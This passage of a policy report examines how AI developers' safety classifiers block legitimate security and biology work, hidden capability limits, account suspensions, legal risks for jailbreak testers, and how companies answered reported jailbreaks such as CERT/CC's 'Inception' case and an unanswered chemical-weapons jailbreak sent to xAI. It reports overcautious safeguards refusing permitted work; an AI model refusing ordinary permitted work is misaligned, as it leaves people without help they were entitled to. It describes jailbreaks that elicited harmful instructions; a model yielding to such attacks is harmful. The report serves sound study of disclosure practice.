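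Anthropic later narrowed the safeguards with Fable 5.1 in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though Anthropic still rerouted penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs. The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure, since interventions can also fall because the developer has decided to permit more.

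Fable 5.2 reduced cyber blocks by about another 60% in early tests, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before. If both reductions applied to the same work, a coder would now see about a sixth of the original interventions. This is a rough estimate because the 5.2 tests covered more products than Claude Code. Anthropic also hasn't given a starting rate for either reduction, so a 60% cut could take a security researcher from five blocks in 100 requests to two, or from 50 to 20.

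### Blocked security and public health work

Most of the evidence that moderation hinders legitimate work comes from individuals. When Fable 5 launched, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said it rejected anything remotely connected to cybersecurity, even a request to read a blog post. SC Media quotes her and the security specialist Matt Suiche, who said asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards.

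Similar complaints had begun with earlier models. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked in April after asking Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code. The same month, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the researcher Tim Becker had tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. Once something in a conversation had triggered the safeguards, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to start over. OpenAI's users also had trouble, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, points to dozens of false-alarm reports on the public page for the company's Codex tool.

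These accounts are believable, especially since Anthropic acknowledges that many users have found Fable's safeguards too broad. But people rarely post about requests that worked, so the complaints don't measure how often legitimate requests fail.

WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports an early test in which the model attempted all 200 tasks in a vulnerability-fixing benchmark without a safety refusal. Anthropic lists fixing known flaws as a benign use, so the result is consistent with the intended design. It doesn't contradict reports of problems from people whose work involves exploits, and counting refusals might also miss requests that another model answered.

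Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of almost every session. In one session he had typed only "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. A greeting can't be the reason, so the classifier may have reacted to something else the model had read, such as stored memory. That explanation is a guess, but the case shows why users need to know what triggered a block as well as that one occurred.

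Biology users were likely to be blocked from the start, because Anthropic chose to reroute most biology and chemistry requests instead of delaying the model's release. In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier follows. The classifier now flags harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than at launch. The change helps students more than professionals, because requests about life sciences research and development still go to Opus.

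People who use a model through another company's product may find it harder to get help. In the thread *Request blocked by Anthropic*, Cursor told a customer that it only relayed requests and couldn't change the decision, and that the filter checks the whole conversation and codebase. In another thread, *Cyber blocks*, a user had applied to Anthropic for verified access and been told to go through Cursor, which didn't offer it yet. Anthropic's programme now accepts applications through third-party platforms, provided the platform supplies an enrolment link.

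### Suspensions and appeals

There is less evidence that developers suspend researchers, and it is anecdotal. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives totals for all users in the second half of 2024. The company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. That means about 3% of banned users appealed, and about 4% of appeals succeeded.

A low success rate for appeals could mean that nearly all the bans were correct, or that reviewers rarely changed their minds. The low number of appeals is also hard to interpret, because someone running hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban. The figures don't separate researchers from other users and are two years old, so they can't show whether safety testing carries a high risk of suspension.

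Individual reports don't settle this either. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow* (2026), a developer on OpenAI's forum described what seemed to be enforcement against their account, and suspected that using Codex on two computers through a remote connection had caused it. The developer was not testing the model's safeguards. Becker and Helton had requests blocked, which is less serious than a ban.

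Milder penalties can still interfere with testing. OpenAI's account-level checks for GPT-5.6 were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them. A researcher who needs 150 attempts to document a rare failure could remain under these checks for as long as she keeps testing. OpenAI said that notices about the checks don't in themselves mean it has found a violation.

OpenAI's users can contest one of these blocks by pressing the thumbs-down button, though this doesn't immediately lift account-level checks. If harmless or authorised work is blocked repeatedly, the company asks users to send Support the exact message, the time, the model and, if possible, the request ID. Members of Anthropic's verification programme can report a suspected false alarm through a form, and Anthropic (2026) promises to review each block reported.

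A banned Claude user can log in to find an appeal form, and a member of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review. All banned users can export data, but Anthropic may restrict which data, depending on the violation. A researcher's conversations with Claude may be her only proof of a flaw, so she should save her prompts and the answers elsewhere before she sends anything likely to trigger enforcement.

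### What moderation does to a flaw report

Two people who send the same prompt to "Fable 5.1" may be testing different systems. One may have memory switched on, or an earlier request about exploits still in the conversation. It can also matter when they opened their accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation and still keep the record of the model's reasoning, because competitors had used this to copy its models, but existing accounts could still do it. If a researcher with an old account found a jailbreak that relied on such edits, a colleague with a new account would be unable to reproduce it.

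Developers also update classifiers without changing the model's name. Anthropic's August biology update reached its own apps and platform before it reached the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the meantime, someone repeating a biology test through one of those services would have been testing the older classifier.

Rerouting can distort a measured failure rate. Suppose a researcher sends 50 prompts in one conversation in a Claude app, and Fable gives a harmful answer to four of the first ten. The next prompt triggers a switch to Opus, which answers the remaining 40 safely. If she misses the notice, she will report that Fable failed on 8% of prompts, when it failed on 40% of those it answered. She could avoid this by starting a new conversation for each prompt or by turning off automatic switching.

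Silent changes are worse because careful record-keeping doesn't help. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that made it less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a long technical document, and said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage. But users got no notice when the safeguard affected their requests.

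*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over the limits. Anthropic had estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. WinBuzzer (2026) noted that people who probe advanced models were more likely to be affected than casual users. A researcher who saw Fable do poorly on a training program could not have known whether she had found a weakness in the model or a limit Anthropic had added.

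Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the switch visible. Its explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes time to build, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. An attacker who can't tell when a safeguard has acted will also find it harder to get around, but people trying to report a fault can't tell either. Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

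Researchers may also change their behaviour to protect their accounts. Someone who depends on Claude or ChatGPT for her job has good reason to stop after a warning, even if she hasn't run enough tests to prove her finding. She might instead open a second account under another email address. That protects her main account, but it makes her look more like an attacker, because companies that copy models often use thousands of fake accounts. The developer also can't see that the person sending the bad prompts has a history of useful reports. There are no good figures on how many researchers do either.

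### Can verification separate testers from attackers?

Developers reply that they can't identify a tester from the prompt alone, since an attacker may send the same one. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

Letting people explain themselves in the prompt wouldn't solve this, since a criminal can type "I have permission" too. Anthropic's testers treat a model's tendency to accept such claims as a weakness, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted them somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The developers are right not to trust these claims, at least for hacking, but that does not justify hiding a safeguard or leaving a mistaken block in place.

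Verified access is a good option for people defending software, but it doesn't eliminate false flags. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused or blocked when doing work their tier allows. OpenAI gives a similar warning, and its Support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

Verification also excludes some people. Since 1 October, an individual who wants OpenAI's reduced cyber safeguards has needed a paid plan and a physical security key, and the programme isn't available in every region. These precautions are sensible for an account that criminals would like to steal, but harder to justify for a student who only wants to report that the public chatbot gave a dangerous answer.

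People who test safeguards need the public version of a model, with its classifiers on, and an account that the developer won't restrict for triggering them. OpenAI has switched off account bans for testers at the UK AI Security Institute. It could offer verified researchers a more limited exemption, under which its staff would still monitor their accounts but treat failed attacks on the safeguards as tests. A criminal who passed the identity check could abuse this exemption, but the classifiers would still be running and OpenAI would know whose account it was.

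## Usage terms, legal risk and safe harbour

Testing a model's safeguards, for example by getting a chatbot to write something forbidden, usually breaks the developer's terms of use, whatever the researcher's motive. The developer can close her account and might in theory sue her. A criminal charge is much less likely, though that depends on what she asked for and how she got access.

### What the terms forbid

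A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. Each user accepts the terms of service as a contract when opening an account, and breaking the usage policy also breaks that contract. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as jailbreaking.

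Other clauses can restrict ordinary parts of a test. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use prohibited bypassing safety measures or rate limits, extracting output automatically, and reverse engineering the service. Suppose a researcher uses a script to send ChatGPT the same jailbreak prompt 150 times, then compares the answers to work out which filter is failing. The prompt breaks the rule against bypassing safety measures, the script may break the rule against automatic extraction, and a strict lawyer could call her analysis reverse engineering.

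Usage terms give companies the grounds they need to remove scammers. But Longpre and colleagues complain that developers often claim in their documentation to support independent research without saying which tests they allow.

Some terms discourage research that could hurt a company in court. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model people could download and run themselves, ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

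### What can happen to a tester

Losing an account is the most realistic risk for researchers, because a company can close one without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Their examples of legal threats came mostly from ordinary security research and social media.

A company could also sue for breach of contract. It would normally have to show that the breach caused it a loss, which would be hard if the researcher paid for her 150 prompts and told nobody but the company. Defending a lawsuit would still be expensive, so even a weak threat could deter a researcher who doesn't have an employer's lawyers to defend her.

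Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who, fearing these consequences, tested milder attacks than they otherwise would have or shared results only with close contacts. These accounts leave out people who avoided the research entirely because of the terms, so they can't be used to estimate how many did.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It allows civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could try to use it against someone who used a model in an unintended way, though they acknowledge the legal analysis is complicated.

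In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court made it harder to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who misuse access they already have. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act restricts which parts of a computer someone may enter, not their reasons for entering. By the same reasoning, a tester who types a forbidden question into her own account has probably not violated the Act. Someone who uses a flaw to read another customer's conversations faces a much greater legal risk.

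A researcher who opens a second account after a suspension takes a bigger legal risk than she did with the first. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept collecting data after Facebook told it to stop. That case did not involve a language model, so a court could rule differently on one that did.

According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek CFAA charges over "good faith" security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. Research on a prompt injection that leaks data fits this definition. It is less clear whether research on a chatbot that gives some patients worse advice than others does, because it may not involve a security flaw. The policy also does not stop companies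 from bringing civil claims.

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that part of the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. The *Times* was gathering evidence for a lawsuit, not reporting a flaw, but the accusation helps explain why testers worry about legal risk.

### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption for testing AI systems for bias and other harmful output.

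The Register recommended refusing, mainly because she thought the researchers didn't need it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) examines each supposed lock:

- **Accounts.** Someone who signs up again after a ban is still using a valid login. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. Breaking into the login system could be.
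- **Rate limits.** These ask users to slow down and don't require a key. A researcher who waits longer between requests is complying with the limit.
- **Safeguards against harmful output.** A nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through them, so they don't control access to a copyrighted work. The system also seems to process a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, so the prompt doesn't disable anything.

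The Register of Copyrights thought the research would qualify as fair use even if it involved copying. But an exemption would not have solved the researchers' main problem, that companies could still close their accounts. On this point she quoted the paper by Longpre and colleagues, which says that legal protection alone doesn't prevent suspensions.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Hacking Policy Council, one of the groups that had asked for the exemption, had repeatedly urged the Office to confirm that these techniques don't violate section 1201. The Register's view was only a partial win for testers because she based it on what she called a thin record and considered only models that companies run as online services. She also said she was not approving of the conduct.

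The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which must advise on these decisions, was less sure. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), it agreed that section 1201 would not apply to most of the activities, but thought certain prompts might violate it and supported an exemption. A court could side with either agency. The Librarian accepted the advice of the Register of Copyrights, called the process "ill-suited" to fundamental questions about new technology, and urged Congress to consider the issue.

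Petitions for the next round closed in August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets comment deadlines from 7 December 2026 to 22 March 2027. The Office has sorted the requests into ten classes. Anyone who wants to support AI testing should check the October notice to see whether one of them covers it.

### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

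Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim, and waive any terms that forbid the work. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, but in a dispute the researcher would have to justify her conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

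Under the technical safe harbour, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer a transparent appeal and reinstate people it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might harm its interests.

Both promises would cover any output the usage policy forbids, not only security flaws. One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. This is easy to answer for lawsuits, because a court would look at what the criminal had done and deny him protection if he had broken the rules. It is harder to answer for accounts, because a criminal could keep using his account while someone reviews his appeal.

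As a partial solution, Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, government bodies or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance. Each would issue access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has similarly given researchers access to social media data through the University of Michigan. Vouching in advance would suit a graduate student better than a freelancer with no institutional affiliation. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

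Before the paper came out, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) then made the argument to US policymakers, pointing out that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

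### HackerOne's version

The bounty platform HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It is a standard promise that any company running a programme on the platform can adopt. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* lists the main commitments. Companies that adopt it recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant a limited exemption from restrictive terms, and support researchers if third parties make claims against them.

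HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page says the platform's AI safe harbour covers testing for safety bypasses and unintended outputs, which its older safe harbour for security research did not clearly cover. New programmes get the older version by default but have to opt in to the AI one. Once a company has opted in, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off.

HackerOne also says that a company should not decide by itself what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively. This is close to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. None of the listed commitments clearly promises not to suspend researchers' accounts, so the technical safe harbour they also proposed is mostly missing.

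### A jailbreak outside the policy

Suppose a freelance researcher uses a jailbreak to make a company's chatbot write convincing phishing emails. The company's disclosure policy excludes jailbreaks. She repeats the jailbreak often enough to measure how reliably it works, sends none of the emails, and reports the method privately.

The answer depends on how the company worded its promise. The table applies several published clauses to her case. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta clauses date from 2024, so she should check the current versions.

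| Promise | What it covers | Does it help her? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Model vulnerability research and academic model safety research | Perhaps, though an academic would have a better claim |
| Anthropic and Meta, 2024 | Traditional security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | Not reliably |
| IBM, 2025 | Good-faith research on security flaws that avoids harm to people and to IBM | Only if the jailbreak counts as a security flaw |
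| GitHub | Research that follows its bounty policy, plus accidental or good-faith violations of the policy | Arguably |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour, 2026 | Good-faith AI research, including safety bypasses | Probably, if the chatbot itself is in scope |

GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells an AI coding assistant, promises not to pursue "accidental or good faith violations of this policy". A researcher who deliberately violated one of the policy's exclusions could still argue that she acted in good faith. GitHub could reply that good faith includes respecting an exclusion she had read.

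IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". The Justice Department's definition covers only harm to individuals and the public. IBM may have meant damage to its servers, but a researcher planning to publish an embarrassing result could reasonably worry that the requirement also covers harm to IBM's reputation.

Under HackerOne's safe harbour, a researcher needs to check exactly what the company has excluded. HackerOne bases scope on the assets a programme lists, such as a particular website or chatbot, and adopting the safe harbour doesn't change that list. If the chatbot is listed and the company merely refuses to pay for jailbreaks, the safe harbour should still cover her testing. If the chatbot isn't listed, her position is much weaker.

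A researcher who jailbreaks a model by typing prompts into her own account probably hasn't broken the CFAA or section 1201. But she has broken the terms of service, and under most of these safe harbour clauses the company could close her account without breaking its promise. HackerOne sensibly advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, but a company that doesn't answer jailbreak reports may not answer that question either.

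### What a company's promise can't do

A company's safe harbour limits what that company will do, but it can't bind prosecutors. GitHub, for example, promises not to notify law enforcement about good-faith violations, but the police could learn of them another way.

The risk of prosecution is greatest when the output itself is illegal. In some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images, even as a test, and Longpre and colleagues think governments may need to pass laws to protect people who test whether a model will generate them. Some DMCA violations are also crimes when committed wilfully for private financial gain. A prosecutor could try to argue that a bounty is such a gain, although the Copyright Office's reasoning suggests that an ordinary jailbreak prompt doesn't violate the DMCA.

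HackerOne's AI safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so other companies can still object to the testing. If a shoe shop adopts it for a chatbot built on another company's model, the shop can authorise testing of its chatbot but can't waive the model developer's terms. The developer might notice the testers' adversarial prompts and block the shop's access to the model.

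### Does fear of lawsuits keep developers silent?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers' own fear of lawsuits explains some unanswered jailbreak reports. They cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that liability can deter developers from documenting the risks of their models. They also point to SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI testified in support of the bill in April 2026 but backed away after a public backlash.

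The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not how its staff handle vulnerability reports in practice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on liability don't predict much about their reporting channels. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start, yet both companies pay for some jailbreaks and restrict what the finders can say.

The scholars' warning also applies better to records a developer creates itself, such as internal tests, than to outside reports. An outside report exists whether or not the company replies, and the finder has a dated copy. If someone later gets hurt, ignoring the report could look worse in court than answering it. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer to have no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Fear of liability explains missing channels better than it explains unanswered emails.

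Fear of lawsuits is a plausible explanation for AI companies' slow or missing replies to vulnerability reports, but it is unproven without data on response times. Such data could help distinguish it from overwork, because an overworked team would be slow to answer every report, while a team afraid of lawsuits would be unusually quiet about the most dangerous findings.

### What the law requires developers to do with reports

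The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes the most direct duty, requiring companies that sell digital products in the EU to have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address and deal with vulnerabilities that outsiders report. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave companies until December 2027 to meet these duties, although *Policy Pulse* told manufacturers they needed the policy by 11 September 2026. The Act set that earlier date for reporting actively exploited flaws to the authorities.

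The Act should help someone who finds a data leak in an AI app. It probably won't help with a jailbreak that produces only harmful text, because the Act is about cybersecurity. It also doesn't stop a company from suing the finder.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does more for testers. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta declined to sign. Its safety chapter calls for companies to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. Companies also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. These commitments come close to both parts of the 2024 proposal.

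Under the code, a company's disclosure procedure also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. This limit is hard to reconcile with a permanent non-disclosure agreement. But companies choose the evaluators from among applicants, so the protection may not extend to bounty participants and is unlikely to cover a freelancer who simply opened an account.

US states have focused on developers' duties. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found that none of ten state frontier AI bills has a safe harbour for people who use AI in security research. Michigan's HB 4668 counts a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" among the incidents large developers must deal with. This duty may make developers quicker to block authorised security tests.

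California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's emergency services office to set up a channel, separate from the companies' own, for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The threshold is high, and a jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone would not normally meet it. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees but not outside researchers.

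Some European governments have proposed laws to protect security researchers. A British draft would create a defence to computer misuse charges, but *Policy Pulse* reported an analysis that it would cover only about 300 of 69,600 security professionals. Researchers would need to be UK nationals with chartered status, and the defence would apply only to scanning systems for flaws. *Policy Pulse* also described a Latvian draft that would let anyone probe the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure, as long as they accessed only the data needed to find a flaw. Neither draft would clearly protect someone who types a jailbreak into a commercial chatbot.

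## Case reports: what happened after researchers reported

Companies' responses to researchers who report flaws in AI products have ranged from a public thank-you to a single automated email. Often only the researcher has described what happened, which makes it hard to tell whether the company fixed the flaw without announcing it.

### Two jailbreaks that worked on most chatbots

In April 2025 CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), a notice about two jailbreaks that each worked on most leading chatbots with almost the same wording. Dave Kuszmar had reported the first, which he named "Inception", and Jacob Liddle the second. According to the notice, the first affected services from eight companies and the second affected all of them except Meta's. Either could get a chatbot to give instructions on drugs, weapons, phishing emails or malware.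 CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many systems.

CERT/CC gave some companies more notice than others. The table shows when it notified each company, how long that was before publication on 25 April, and whether it recorded a statement from the company in reply.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement |
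|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

CERT/CC doesn't explain why it notified X a month after most of the other companies. It lists X as the company behind Grok, although xAI developed the model, so the notice may not have gone straight to the people who could fix the problem. CERT/CC also names Microsoft's Copilot assistant as affected by both jailbreaks but doesn't list Microsoft among the companies it contacted. It may have reached Microsoft some other way, or not at all.

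The notice also contradicts itself about how the companies responded. Under "Solution", CERT/CC writes that various affected vendors have provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But in its company-by-company record, the only statement is DeepSeek's. CERT/CC writes that it has received no statement from the other six companies and lists their status as "unknown" for both jailbreaks.

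The companies may have told CERT/CC about fixes informally, for example in an engineer's email, without approving a statement for publication. In that case, CERT/CC's record of formal statements and its summary of the fixes would both be correct. Alternatively, CERT/CC may have overstated what DeepSeek said in its single reply. That seems less likely, because DeepSeek promised only to keep improving its protections and didn't mention having changed anything. CERT/CC must have had some other reason to write that services had changed, unless the sentence was a mistake.

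The notice is little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular chatbot is safe. Suppose a school runs its homework helper on Mistral's model. For the curl bug, the school's technician could have checked the version number and installed the update. Here there is no version to check or CVE number to look up, and CERT/CC doesn't say whether Mistral was one of the companies that made changes. CERT/CC revised the notice four days after publishing it, but the company entries still carry the original date.

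### DeepSeek's "not affected"

CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the companies affected by both jailbreaks, but its record gives DeepSeek's status for the first one as "not affected".

DeepSeek said in a statement that its staff had looked at an example in which the model appeared to reveal its hidden instructions and some internal settings. They decided that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked, so they classed the report as a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not as a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

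DeepSeek accepted that someone had got past its safeguards, so "not affected" seems to mean only that it didn't consider the bypass a vulnerability. A researcher who used CERT/CC's records to count affected companies would wrongly count DeepSeek as unaffected.

Opening a report with a leak helps the finder only if the leak is real. Language models are good at inventing plausible secrets, and a company that can show the secret is fake has an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the report.

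### What the coordinator achieved

CERT/CC got the two findings published, with credit to both finders, although it had recorded no statement from six of the seven companies it contacted. A finder who had signed one of the current biology bounty agreements couldn't have published through CERT/CC without the company's consent. The fifty-day wait was also reasonable, well short of the usual 90 days.

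SecurityWeek reports that CERT/CC also published a jailbreak Kuszmar found in ChatGPT-4o, known as Time Bandit. By July 2026 he was calling for companies to slow deployment and be more open, and for large-scale research into the safety of language models before society relies on them further (Kuszmar, 2026, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*). His methods worked on nearly all the major models, which supports the claim that the problem extends across the industry. His experience is weaker evidence about how well companies handle reports, because a company could respond promptly to every report and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak.

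### An unanswered report to xAI

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address xAI provides for safety problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a hugely destructive chemical weapon. When he and Gleave described the case in August 2026, he had received only an automated reply.

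This case is the most worrying because the finding was so serious and the researcher had reported it the way the company asked. An automated reply shows that an email arrived, but not that anyone read it, so it falls short of the acknowledgement that CISA and its partners recommend.

This is only one report, and the public account comes from someone campaigning for better disclosure rules. xAI could have read the email and blocked the jailbreak without replying. It might also have stayed silent for fear of creating a record that someone could use in a lawsuit. But even if xAI fixed the problem, without a reply Barton-Cooper could find out whether it was safe to discuss the method only by running the jailbreak again, which would mean asking for more forbidden material.

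CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests options for finders dealing with a vendor known for treating reporters badly, for example by retaliating or threatening to sue. They can report anonymously, ask a coordinator to act as a neutral third party or to pass the report on without naming them, or publish it themselves. CERT/CC still recommends trying to give the vendor a chance to fix the flaw before making it public.

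Two of these options work less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary bugs. Publishing a method that produces instructions for chemical weapons could get people killed, so it is a poor way to put pressure on a company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave named the company and described the outcome but left out the method.

Anonymous reporting also protects a finder less when the flaw is in a commercial chatbot. She can test a bug in curl on her own computer without the curl project knowing, but to jailbreak a chatbot she has to type every prompt into the company's own system. If the company still has its logs, it could search them for the reported prompt and find her account, even if a coordinator kept her name out of the report. A finder worried about losing her account should assume that the company can identify her.

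### When the finder has contacts

FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release, and Gleave has personal contacts at others, so reporting vulnerabilities should be much easier for it than for a lone researcher. Companies do listen to FAR.AI, but they still dispute its findings and don't guarantee that they will act on them.

Developers may leave a reported jailbreak unblocked because there are so many others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If one team can find that many, blocking the one in a report may make little difference to a determined attacker. A developer could sensibly spend the time on a broader defence instead and release it when it is ready.

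That would justify a delay, but not a refusal to explain it. A developer could tell FAR.AI that it had grouped the finding with 30 similar ones and planned to retrain a classifier in March. FAR.AI could then judge whether the plan was reasonable and check in April whether it had worked. Gleave's account includes no company names or dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the delays were or whether some companies behaved better than others.

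The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested with OpenAI's agreement, fared better. OpenAI met the institute's testers regularly and worked to block what they found. These cases suggest that a finder's relationship with a company affects the company's response at least as much as its published rules do, although three finders are far too few to prove it.

### A jailbreak claimed on social media

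Some finders go public without first reporting privately to the company. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny said they had got useful information from the model on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also posted several screenshots and what they said were the model's hidden instructions. A different report led the US government to suspend access to the model.

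Anthropic disputed the claim when SecurityWeek asked about it. SecurityWeek's Kovacs reported that the company examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the others contained only general, public information that would not meaningfully help anyone do harm. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

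Both sides could have been honest, since Pliny may have missed a notice that an older model had answered in Fable's place. Only Anthropic can check its logs to see which model answered, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

The wider review is less convincing than the check of the examples, because any jailbreak that fooled the classifiers screening requests might also be missed by similar tools searching past conversations. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic was defending its product and Pliny's reputation was at stake, and no independent judge decided between them.

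Pliny got a detailed answer to a public post, but Barton-Cooper got no answer to a private email. The companies were different, so this doesn't prove that publicity works better, but a researcher who read both stories might reasonably conclude that it does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers already choose to publish on X. They warn that when private channels fail, some people will publish flaws to get attention, to retaliate, or to force a quick fix. They cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products.

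Anthropic has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels is a risk because a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market instead. That makes it harder to understand why its most open channel, the one for cyber jailbreaks, pays nothing.

### Reports that companies acknowledged or fixed

Friendlier exchanges go back several years. Researchers sent preliminary results from *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies acknowledged them. The researchers published their analysis but withheld the exact prompts for their strongest attacks while the problems remained. The acknowledgements don't show that either company fixed the flaws.

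Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes a more recent case in which researchers found a way to read the private reasoning that several developers hide from users. The researchers write in their paper that all the developers acknowledged their report and that the same attacks then stopped working. This is better evidence of a fix than CERT/CC's general remark about changed services, because the people who found the flaw tried it again. The timing makes it likely that the report caused the change, but doesn't prove it.

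The developers had their own reason to act, because competitors can use a model's reasoning to help copy it. Their good response here is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a flaw that mainly hurts someone else.

Willison regretted the fix because the hole had let people see how the models worked through problems. Safety testers also benefit from seeing this reasoning, which can reveal cheating that a model's final answer leaves out.

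### Dozens of flaws in connected software

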